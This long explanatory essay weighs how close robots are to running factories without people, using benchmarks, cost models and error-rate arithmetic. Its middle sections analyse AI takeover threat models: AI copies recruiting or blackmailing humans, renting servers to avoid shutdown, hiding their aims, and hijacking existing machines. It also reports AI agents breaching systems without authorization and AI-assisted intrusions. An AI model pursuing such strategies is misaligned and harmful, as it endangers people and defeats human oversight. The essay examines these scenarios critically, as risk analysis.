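Rare cases are the obstacle most likely to affect robots in the same way. Brooks says in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that they take decades to find and fix unless people carefully restrict where a system operates. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, which left cars blocking junctions. A factory without people could face the same problem if one fault made hundreds of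 robots request help at once.

Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open on a driverless taxi, and other people clean the cars and plug them in. A taxi driver does these jobs as part of the work. Robots that replace factory workers will likewise create small jobs that people have to do.

Legal obstacles affect some robots more than others. Industrial robots must have a stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a humanoid that balances on two legs may fall over when its motors stop. Doubling a humanoid's dimensions makes it about eight times heavier, so a fall becomes far more dangerous. Using wheels instead of legs avoids much of this problem, as does keeping the robots in enclosures away from people, which Agility Robotics currently does with its working humanoids.

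Robots have an advantage over self-driving cars because a factory owner can keep the public out of the building, and a dropped box is less likely to kill someone than a crash. Their task is harder in other ways. A car only has to touch the road, while a robot that handles objects has to deal with how they move or change shape. The developers of self-driving software could also start with durable, mass-produced cars, but the makers of humanoids are still developing the robot's body.

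The obvious reply is that self-driving did arrive. Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the areas where they operate, according to Understanding AI, and Brooks accepts that the company has a chance of succeeding. If the comparison held exactly, robots that handle objects would reach Waymo's current stage in about 2037, with a useful but limited service that still needs people. That would be too late for Cotra's forecast, but it would not support a wait of fifty years. Brooks also counts from a talk he heard in 1987 about a car driving itself near Munich, which makes the delay look much longer than counting from 2015.

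### What it costs to put a robot to work

A robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it, according to Understanding AI. If the price of Binder's $30,000 robot is 40 per cent of the total, the full cost is $75,000. On his assumptions, the robot would then pay for itself in 104 days instead of 42, which is still a very good investment.

The costs become a bigger problem when engineers have to repeat their work for every task. If a robot costs *P* and preparing it for a task costs *E*, a company that uses *N* robots for that task pays *P* + *E*/*N* for each. If *E* is $1 million, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each robot when the company uses a thousand of them, and $200,000 when it uses five. At Binder's $720 a day, the company would recover the cost of each of those five robots in about 320 days. If each earned only $150 a day, like the slower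 robot in the earlier example, it would take more than four years.

This helps explain why companies have already automated most tasks that justify a large effort for a single purpose. The remaining work mostly varies too much, or employs too few people in one place, to justify that effort. In May 2026 a reporter from Understanding AI watched a robot from the company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse in China. It took about 40 seconds per box and needed separate training for every new product. Galbot said that the training took only five minutes and that newer installations worked twice as fast.

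Better general-purpose software could undo this argument by reducing *E*. Rivière and Denain see early evidence that adapting a broadly trained model now works better for manipulation than training a new one for each task. In August 2026 two companies, Generalist and Skild AI, each announced a model that it said could do a new task after one demonstration. These are company claims about learning a task, and the cost of deployment also depends on how often the robot then fails. Neural network failures are hard to debug, which could bring back some of the cost.

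Owners can also arrange the work around the robot. Brooks himself describes how packaging and suction grippers developed together, so that robots could pick up soft parcels more easily. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines, perhaps by giving them bigger knobs. Long experience with industrial automation supports this reply for repetitive work. The reply also weakens Brooks's argument about dexterity, which applies mainly to humanoids meant for unmodified workplaces. The claim that people can rearrange enough of the work in mines, cable repairs and breakdowns in old plants is still a forecast.

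### Whether stronger AI could shorten the wait

Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes large gains in general intelligence, so the past pace of robotics may be a poor guide to how fast engineering will go with AI. When a reader suggested to Brooks that technology cycles were getting shorter, he replied that there was no reason to think this time was different. His historical examples can't prove him right, because none of them involved machines that could do much of the engineering themselves. But nobody has yet shown AI taking a robot from demonstration to reliable product in a fraction of the usual time, so Cotra's argument is also unproven.

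It is also unclear which engineering problems the AI would have to solve. *Why Robotics Is a Pre-Paradigm Field* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) argues that robotics still has no settled theory, and that the current approach of broad training, recorded demonstrations and practice may or may not provide one. If it does, much of the remaining work is refinement, which AI might speed up considerably. If it doesn't, Brooks's ten years may not have started yet for many tasks, although a more capable AI might find the missing method sooner.

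Physical testing limits how much faster engineers could develop robots. Running many robots at once exposes random faults quickly, but a part that wears out after a year of continuous use still takes a year to wear out. They can shorten the test by raising the load or temperature, but only if they already know which kind of wear will cause the failure.

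## The case that AI could cause physical harm without robot factories

If Lee and Brooks are right, robots will need people around them for decades. Some writers think this would offer little protection, because an AI system that can act only through a computer could still cause physical harm before autonomous factories exist. It could get people to do physical work, or it could misuse machines that people have already built.

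Holden Karnofsky sets out the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that many AI systems cooperate against humanity, leaves aside why they would, and asks whether they could win. He argues that they wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. In his example, it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations to train a system that can do any job a person can do remotely, and 10^14 operations a second to run one copy. The computing power used in training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Those copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

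This shows how much thinking AI could do, but people could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects AI systems to guard against that by recruiting people to rent property and computers for them. Because the property would officially belong to those people, the authorities might struggle to recognise the danger. The AI systems could use this base to recruit more allies and eventually build factories, robots and weapons. Factories therefore come late in Karnofsky's scenario, and people help to set them up.

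A critical review in Lawfare of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists three questions the book leaves open. One is whether AI systems with harmful aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Getting people to do the work

Crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to argue that an AI system could also get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. Payment would be the most ordinary way. Waymo already pays gig workers to close car doors, and such workers need not know whether a person or a program assigned the job. People might also take orders from an AI system because their employer had put it in charge, as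 in the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

Some people also grow attached to AI systems. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, even though its flattery was not part of a plan to gather supporters.

Yudkowsky and Soares have only slight evidence of AI bringing people together in the physical world. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people, and another caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Going to a parade is easy and pleasant, and neither case shows that AI could get people to do dangerous work or to keep a power station running for years against their own interests.

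A plot also becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. If each accomplice independently has a 1 per cent chance of going to the police, ten accomplices will all keep quiet about 90 per cent of the time, a hundred about 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand almost never. This applies only to people who know they are part of a plot, since a courier with an innocent-looking parcel has nothing to report. Harms that need few knowing helpers therefore seem more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might need only a couple of assistants in a biology laboratory.

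### Misusing machines that already exist

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Cotra, think software limits today's robots more than hardware does. A sufficiently capable AI could take over robots by hacking or deception, or companies might put it in charge of them. The longer such an AI takes to arrive, the more robots there will be for it to use.

A machine can do only what its tools and position allow. An intruder who took over a welding arm could ruin the cars in front of it but couldn't use it to repair a power line. Existing machines therefore give an attacker much more power to destroy than to build or maintain.

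Software has already destroyed industrial equipment. The first confirmed case was Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel used against control systems in Iran, according to reporting quoted in PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage*. In the second case, hackers kept operators at a German steel mill from shutting down a blast furnace in a controlled way. Germany's information security agency reported "massive damage", but the government never disclosed the extent, according to De Tomas Colatin's *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*.

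More recently, an intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) takes the case from the security company Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026, which covers about forty attacks on industrial organisations. Only a handful reached the machinery. Help Net Security says this is because few of the many people who want to wreck a plant have the engineering knowledge to do it. One group wrote malware to sabotage Israeli water plants, but a mistake in the code stopped it from doing anything.

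AI could make such knowledge easier to obtain. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government bodies, and also tried unsuccessfully to reach the control systems of a water utility that serves Monterrey. The security company Dragos found that the models greatly sped up the use of known hacking methods but invented no new ways to attack industrial controls, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has also reported that an AI model moved a robot arm in a laboratory test. People approved every physical action, and the result still needs independent replication, according to Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*.

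AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' real systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests in 2026 (Sharma, *From chatbots to hackers*, 2026). These incidents are not known to have caused physical damage.

### Why an AI system might keep people alive

An AI system that destroyed the power grid, or killed the people who run it, would endanger itself. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes this argument in a blog post responding to Yudkowsky. He had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The post replies that both sides could lose. Power stations need spare parts made by people. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and only a few companies know how to carry out each step of making new ones.

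A very capable AI might work out how to do all this by itself. But without practice, its survival would depend on untested skills, and if it practiced making chips or maintaining a grid, people would notice far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could instead try to coerce or persuade the workers it needed. Specialists in many countries would then have to cooperate, which is much harder to achieve than winning over a small group it chose.

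*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that robots are hard to hide. Other countries could see an AI system building an industry of ordinary robots and attack it before it was complete. Until the robots could replace everyone, the system would also depend on a few data centres and a steady supply of electricity. The post suggests that construction might take about a year in a country that AI already controlled, and that chip plants would be the main difficulty. A year looks far too short, since the post also says the industry must grow to the size of the world economy. In Binder's model, which assumes capable robots from the start, American energy production takes about four years to double.

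If the argument is right, an AI system with plans for the future would have to keep many people alive and working until it could replace them. Few people seem to have defended in print the stronger claim that AI will always need people and is therefore no great danger. In *Wanted*, an early LessWrong post, a writer collecting such claims under the heading "They Will Need Us" had found only two sources and asked readers for more.

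Yudkowsky and Soares reject the stronger claim, that AI will always need people, in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They write that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". A human and a computer together once played better chess than a computer alone, but adding a human now makes the computer play worse. They expect the same to happen in building power plants. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will need people forever, but it doesn't refute the AI Impacts post, which is about the period before AI can replace them.

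### How much protection dependence gives

AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument assumes an AI system with long-term goals. A system without them would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone, but it would also have less reason to protect its own future. AI Impacts notes that some people kill others and then themselves. The argument also assumes that the AI plans well. A system that overestimated its ability to run the grid might attack anyway and kill people before it failed.

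One reader objected that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it doesn't look for ways around them. This reader thought it more useful to ask how long an AI would need people. For instance, if unused chips keep well, an AI could make a stock that would last five years last about fifty by running a tenth of it at a time. Something would still have to maintain the power supply and cooling throughout.

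AI would not need everyone, either. Cotra guesses that it depends on tens of millions of workers today. Fifty million would be about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Those workers need farmers, doctors and builders, but even if each relied on nine other people, the total would be 500 million. AI could do without the other nine-tenths or more of humanity. Its need for workers would protect those people only indirectly, because many of them are the workers' relatives and harming them would make the workers less cooperative.

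The workers might not be free to quit, either. An AI system that needs electricians could use wages or threats to keep them working. They could strike, but shutting down the power grid would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. People would have an advantage in a long struggle because they can live without electricity, unlike computers, but a large modern city would suffer badly within days of losing power. Refusing to make new chips would do less immediate harm to people, though it could take years to have its full effect, according to the AI Impacts figures.

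The argument that AI's dependence on people would restrain it doesn't apply to accidents or human misuse. A fault in a program can overheat a furnace even if the program depends on people to keep running. The attacker who tried to reach the Monterrey water utility had human motives, which had nothing to do with whether Claude or GPT needed human engineers. Controls on who can use AI and what it can connect to might prevent such harm.

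AI's dependence on people may also end gradually. A respondent to a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, expects that AI could disempower people completely, either in a sudden event or over a longer period. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful because it is profitable. This weakens the AI Impacts point about detection. Investors would back a company that automated its chip plant to save money, so AI could practise making chips openly and with permission, without the alarm that secret practice would cause. No single plant would mark the point at which people stopped being necessary.

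### Which harms need a self-sustaining industry

The LessWrong post on robotic infrastructure distinguishes three extreme outcomes. AI could kill everyone and itself without any robots. It could also rule the world without robots by enslaving people for their labour. Only the third outcome, in which AI rules a world without people, would require an industry that runs without human workers.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, sets a stricter condition for extinction. His team examined how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible. The AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating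 without human support, because some people would survive the first attack and it would have to act again after society had begun to collapse.

The apparent conflict between this last condition and the LessWrong post comes mainly from different assumptions about how long the AI must last. To finish an attack, it might have to run for months or years on existing chips and power stations, which is much easier than making new ones indefinitely. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI which had already taken control would not need to hurry. That is true only if something maintains its hardware while it waits, and a longer wait increases its need for either obedient workers or a self-sustaining industry.

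Harms short of extinction don't require the AI to outlast society. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of those infected would leave more than 800,000 people alive even if everyone caught it, so an almost total catastrophe could still fall outside his team's definition of extinction. Sabotage, industrial accidents, attacks by people who use AI, and even lasting AI rule over human workers are possible without autonomous factories. But AI would need such factories to become permanently independent of people, because that would require self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense.

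## How reliably robots handle objects in 2026

An industry without human workers would need robots that can pick up, fit together and fasten parts thousands of times a day with nobody nearby to help. How close robots are to this depends on how often they succeed, how fast they work, how well they cope with unfamiliar objects and places, and how long a task they can finish. Doing well on one of these measures is only weak evidence of doing well on the others.

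### Five industrial tasks

In their review of February 2026, Rivière and Denain sort tasks into five grades of readiness. At the "early research stage", robots have done only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means that they have shown the separate skills, but under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means that most of the required abilities work with reasonable reliability in a controlled setting. A pilot deployment is real use in a limited area or role, and a production deployment is commercial use with proven economic value. Their verdicts on five industrial tasks range from one end of the scale to the other:

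| Task | Grade | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% in a one-hour company video | About 4 times slower |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower |
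| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Nobody has tried the whole task | – |
| Assembling furniture | Early research stage | Fragments only | – |

Robots are most reliable at warehouse picking, largely because the owner can arrange the warehouse around them. Amazon's Vulcan works in a zone without people, and its arm has a very limited range of movement. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to move the robot into position. In interviews, roboticists put the reliability of warehouse picking above 99 per cent, and possibly at 99.9, but these figures do not come from published counts.

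The parcel result comes from Figure, a company whose humanoid robot sorted packages for an hour in an unedited video. The robot turned parcels to expose their barcodes, handled plastic bags more gently than boxes, and recovered from difficulties. Figure did not show it working with other types or sizes of package.

The cable task is closer to building machines. In one laboratory test, a robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots can plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99 per cent reliability, at human speed. If the claim is accurate, this is one of the strongest results for any assembly task. But those connectors are easy to reach, whereas inside a PC case the robot would have to thread cables through narrow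 gaps in a cramped space where it could see very little.

Rivière and Denain asked whether a robot could assemble a dressing table model it had not trained on within four times the time a person needs. The closest attempt was at Berkeley, where a robot helped assemble a shelf by holding the planks in position while a person drove all the screws. The last plank had special handles for the gripper.

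Some of the best evidence of sustained work comes from laundry. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 per cent and no human help. In three months, its robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. The napkin run supposedly reached 60 per cent of human speed, but the robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds. That would mean a person takes a minute to fold a napkin, and few people need that long. The reliability is still impressive because soft objects lie differently each time, but the results cover only two simple, uniform items.

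### Holson's two lists

In September 2025, Benjie Holson set fifteen household tasks that call for finer handling. Physical Intelligence's robots did ten of them, with an average success rate of 52 per cent. According to Understanding AI, they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the ten. The company also had to train the robots for each task. To train them to turn a sock inside out, its staff recorded 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data.

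Holson nevertheless told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could achieve. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the robots did both with cameras alone. This counts against Brooks's argument that robots will not learn dexterity without touch, at least for these tasks, but it doesn't settle whether they can become reliable without it. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned particular locks.

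In January 2026 Holson published a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. Two of them, taking out the trash and frying an egg, are meant to test longer jobs, though neither takes more than five minutes. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announcement that anyone had done any task on the list. This is weak evidence of a limit on what robots can do, because companies don't have to publish their failures and may have been working on other things. But the first list had led to a well-publicised success in half that time.

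### How much slower robots are

Companies often speed up their videos, so independent timings are useful. PhAIL, a public leaderboard built by the robotics company Positronic, provides one set. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, one at a time, from one plastic tote to another. The operator doesn't know which AI model is controlling the arm. In the launch results, the best model was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a publicly available vision-language-action model, which moved 64 items an hour. A person working by hand moved 1,331, and a person steering the same robot by remote control moved 330.

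Cotra and Lee disagree about how much robots' bodies, rather than their software, hold them back, and these figures give a rough estimate. The person working by hand is about 21 times as fast as the model. Working through the robot slows the person down by a factor of four, and replacing the person with the model slows the work by a further factor of five. Some of the person's slowdown comes from the awkward remote controls, so the arm and gripper account for at most a factor of four. On this task, then, better software could make the existing hardware at least five times faster, which would bring it to about a quarter of human speed.

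Rivière and Denain don't regard speed as the main obstacle, because a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up for being slow. This argument works well for a robot that takes three times as long as a person, but not for one that moves 64 items an hour. In a 20-hour day, that robot would move 1,280 items, slightly fewer than a person moves by hand in one hour.

The model also moved only 48.5 per cent of the items within the time limit, which allowed 30 seconds for each. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, combines delay and failure in one number by counting a failed item as 240 seconds. On this measure, π0.5 averages 78 seconds per item, about seven times as long as the 10.5 seconds for the person operating the robot by remote control. NVIDIA's model GR00T N1.6 did about as well as π0.5, and the test could not show which model was better.

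PhAIL's launch post adds that the robot needed help every four minutes. This interval depends partly on the rules, since a longer time limit lengthens it, and operators had to make a safety stop in only about 4 per cent of π0.5's runs. The test trained every model on the same 13 hours of demonstrations, using the standard recipe from that model's developer, whereas a company preparing a robot for a customer would adjust the training to the job. The results therefore show what a buyer could expect from following the published instructions for a public model, and the best private systems may do considerably better.

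### How many attempts a claim needs

Some developers report much higher success rates, such as the 99 per cent Generalist claims for its model GEN-1. Such figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tasks and how much to train for them. A success rate is also less certain when it is based on few attempts. Arkhangelskiy surveyed thirteen well-known papers on robot models and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 attempts per task. None gave a confidence interval, the range within which the true success rate probably lies.

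If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 58 and 92 per cent. A robot would have to complete about 300 attempts without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time. Showing a rate of at least 99.9 per cent would take about 3,000 such attempts. At 27 seconds each, as in the connector test, they would take more than 22 hours of continuous work, and someone would have to reset the equipment between attempts.

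Simulation avoids this cost, but its success rates may not carry over to real machines. NVIDIA reports that its simulated benchmark ranks models in much the same order as RoboArena, in which volunteers compare pairs of models on real robots. That supports using the simulator to choose between models, but not to predict how often a model will succeed in a workshop. Real-robot rankings have weaknesses too. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, reports that some teams volunteered to judge for RoboArena but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, and treats this as a sign of gaming.

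Robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to a widely repeated figure from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reported by Ticong (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. The index draws on BEHAVIOR-1K, a large simulated set of household activities, and RLBench, a simulated set of more limited tasks. The figure is a useful corrective to videos of robots doing housework, but it overstates the difficulty for industry because factories are much more orderly than homes.

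### Unfamiliar objects and places

A repair robot has to apply what it has learned to new situations more than a machine that does one job in one place, because damage varies and the broken machine may be anywhere. Developers disagree about how well robots can do this. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that coping with a new background is "basically 'solved'", at least for his company. At a trade show in March 2026, Generalist's robot put a phone into its box and took it out again, although the company said it had not trained the robot for this task in the exhibition hall. Florence was less sure that robots could cope with changes to the object. For example, a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might not manage a backpack with buckles.

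Independent tests support part of his claim. For *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test rig for about $1,050 from a cheap robot arm, two cameras and a photographer's light box. They recorded 50 demonstrations for each of ten tabletop tasks, trained seven models on them, and tested each model five times per task. The best model, again π0.5, succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts when the scenes resembled the training and in 35 per cent when they had new colours, shapes or instructions.

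The second figure covers only eight of the ten tasks, and on those eight the fall is from 55 to 35 per cent. Part of this fall may be chance, since on the five tasks that involved moving or folding things, successes fell from 17 to 12 in 25 attempts. Two other models did as well or better on these five tasks after the change. The clearest weakness was in counting. Huang and colleagues trained the models to shake a pepper pot, lift a bowl or press a button a certain number of times, then asked for a different number. π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts. Models often kept shaking the pot and never put it down. A robot that can't keep track of what it has already done would struggle to tighten six bolts in sequence.

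A person with no experience of the rig built a second one elsewhere, to check that the original was not responsible for the results. Huang and colleagues repeated five familiar tasks on the second rig, where π0.5 had a success rate of 68 per cent, against 72 per cent on the original.

Even a small change to the equipment can make a robot less reliable. In the PhAIL tests, GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points when the camera was on the opposite side from the tote being filled and the other tote blocked its view, even though the robot had a second camera on its wrist. π0.5 was much less affected. A factory could avoid this problem by fixing the camera in a good position, but a robot reaching into a damaged machine would often have an obstructed view.

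Homes vary more than factories. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot folding 50 items it had never seen, in a home that was new to it. Figure reports that its model Helix 2.5 succeeded 56 per cent of the time in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without its data on human behaviour. Both results come from the companies themselves. Figure's result suggests that the right training data can greatly improve performance in unfamiliar homes, though 56 per cent is far too low for unattended work.

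### How robots fail, and whether they notice

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four models on the same type of cheap arm, in 320 attempts at four tasks, and recorded their failures. The models' average success rates ranged from 32.5 to 56 per cent. They moved a pen across the table in 70 to 95 per cent of attempts and put one into a pen holder in 45 to 80 per cent, but packed several snacks into a box in only 10 to 55 per cent. When the task was to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others, no model succeeded in more than 10 per cent of attempts. Handling several objects was therefore harder for the models than the precise movement needed to fit a pen into a holder.

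In more than nine out of ten failed attempts, the robot did not get or keep a firm grip. It also almost always repeated a movement without making progress. Often it carried on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to where the object should go. This happened in 46 per cent of π0.5's failures and 98 per cent of ACT's, a model that learned only from the task demonstrations. Yu and Qiu describe each failure as having one main cause, but the shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so the categories must overlap. The arm has loose joints and imprecise motors, so a better one would probably drop fewer things.

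Once something had gone wrong, the robots usually failed to correct it. π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 such errors and SmolVLA, the weakest model, from 1 of 31. Skild AI has shown a better recovery, in which a robot straightened misaligned wireless earphones as it put them into their case, though magnets in the case probably helped.

A robot has to notice an error before it can correct it. Developers increasingly give this job to general AI models that watch a recording and judge whether the task succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen such models on 2,197 recordings from fourteen sources. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages accuracy on successful attempts and accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks that depend on close contact between parts, no model scored above 0.60.

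The models did well when they could recognize a failure by which object had moved, but badly when they had to tell whether a peg was fully inserted or had stopped just short. In doubtful cases, they tended to report success. In a factory, that is worse than a false alarm because the bad part moves on to the next station. Cropping the picture to the relevant part improved the best model by about two percentage points.

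A factory can also check an assembly without a camera, by passing current through a connector or turning a joint under load. For many machine parts, such tests would avoid the weakness that Navasardyan and colleagues found, but each part would need a purpose-built test.

A robot model can also warn of a failure before it happens. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,000 hours of robot data, including over 1,000 hours of failures, to estimate its own progress and how uncertain each movement is. In their own tests, uncertainty jumped about 1.5 seconds before a failure on average, with the alarm set to allow false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs. That may be long enough to stop an arm, but they have not yet used the warning to trigger a correction.

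Anthropic has tested language models as supervisors of robot models. Newer language models are better at recognising when a proposed movement will fail, but a robot model still does worse overall with a supervisor than without one, apparently because the supervisor also interferes with movements that would have worked. The strongest supervisors help on tasks that the robot model can't do alone.

### Long tasks and chained errors

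Even a small error rate at each step can make a long job likely to fail. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *p*^*n*. The table shows this probability for jobs of different lengths.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
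| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Suppose a robot arm has six joints and each joint takes 50 steps of picking, fitting and fastening to assemble, for a total of 300 steps. If robots completed each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, only about one arm in twenty would come out right the first time, compared with about three in four if the success rate were 99.9 per cent.

A robot is more likely to finish a long job if it can correct its own errors. If a step succeeds at the first attempt with probability *p*, and the robot notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the step's overall chance of success is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 99 per cent and *r* at 90 per cent, that is 99.9 per cent, and a job of 100 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 37. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as making first attempts fail a tenth as often. With a recovery rate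 of 31 per cent, which π0.5 achieved on the cheap arm, the same job would succeed about half the time.

The share *r* depends on how often the robot notices an error and how often it then repairs it. If it noticed three errors in four and repaired all of those, the 100-step job would succeed 78 per cent of the time. A checker that also raised false alarms, wrongly rejecting one good step in ten, would interrupt a 100-step job about ten times, and each unnecessary repair could break something.

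The formula also assumes that the robot can undo its mistakes. It can pick up a dropped towel, but a stripped thread or a cracked circuit board requires a new part, and a screw that falls into a gearbox may require taking the gearbox apart. Repeated attempts are also not always independent. A robot that misses a part because of a reflection will probably miss it again, and the loops that Yu and Qiu recorded show robots doing roughly this. But a factory doesn't need every product to be right the first time. It can divide the work into short stages, test the result of each and set aside any that fail. This keeps errors from building up, as long as a person or machine deals with the rejects.

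Robots are still tested on short tasks. According to Understanding AI, the best demonstrations involve jobs that take a person several minutes at most, while a mechanic may spend hours rebuilding an engine. Physical Intelligence's latest model can store up to 15 minutes of its own work by compressing its observations into text. Skild AI says its model can learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from one demonstration.

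Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, is not worried about this limit. He thinks robot companies should focus on tasks of five to ten minutes, and he expects general AI models to plan the longer jobs. Those models could plausibly do the planning, given how quickly they have improved at long tasks on a computer. The objection in Understanding AI is that people often change the plan because of what they discover while working. A mechanic who feels a bolt starting to give way stops and tries something else. A planner that receives only reports of success or failure would have no information about the bolt until after it had broken.

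### Skills for building or mending a robot

Most of the tested tasks involve moving or folding things, which matters for supplying a factory but is only a small part of making a machine. Assembling a robot joint mainly involves fitting, fastening and connecting parts, and at least partial measurements exist for several of these jobs.

Robots have had the best results with connectors so far, if CATL's claim holds. They are less reliable at fitting small parts. Lou and colleagues had a robot pick up a part, push its 3-by-5-millimetre tip into a slot and then line up two small screw tips with their holes. Their model succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 4 for a newer version of GR00T and none for π0.5. When inserting a battery, their model succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and π0.5 in 10. Lou and colleagues were testing their own model, and each task needed between 500 and 1,200 recorded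 examples. Recording that many is reasonable for a part that a factory installs a million times, but not for a repair it makes once a year.

In this evidence, robots are weakest at driving screws and using tools. In the furniture test a person drove the screws, and nobody has announced a robot that can hammer a nail as Holson's second list requires. This weakness matters more for repair than for production. A scripted machine can drive screws into parts that a clamp holds in exactly the right place, but a repair robot has to bring the tool to a machine in whatever position that machine stopped.

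Repair also requires taking things apart. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has both plugged in and unplugged power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer. Those cables were undamaged and easy to reach. A worn robot joint may have a seized screw, a broken clip or a cable buried behind other parts, and none of these tests included such problems.

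## How robots learn to handle objects and how fast they are improving

A robot that cannot free a seized screw today may manage it in two years, so a forecast has to consider both how good robots are now and how fast they are improving. Most of the robots in those tests learned from recorded examples. Their progress therefore depends on how much useful data developers can collect and how well a model applies it to new tasks. General-purpose AI systems such as Claude and GPT might also change the pace if they can steer robots or speed up the engineering.

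### From camera image to movement

*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a VLA, which has two main parts. One is a vision-language network already trained on pictures and text, so it can connect the word "plate" with the look of a plate. The network takes in the robot's camera image and a written instruction. It divides the image into patches and the instruction into word fragments, represents each as a list of numbers, and combines the lists over many layers to produce a representation of the scene in relation to the instruction.

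The other part, the action module, uses this result to produce a "chunk", a short series of movements for the arm and gripper. The robot makes the movements, the camera takes new pictures, and the process starts again. GEN-1.5, the latest model from the company Generalist, takes in up to 30 seconds of past images and sensor readings and outputs 100 movements a second. At that rate, a chunk of 50 movements would last half a second. Longer chunks require fewer calculations, but the robot reacts later if an object slips.

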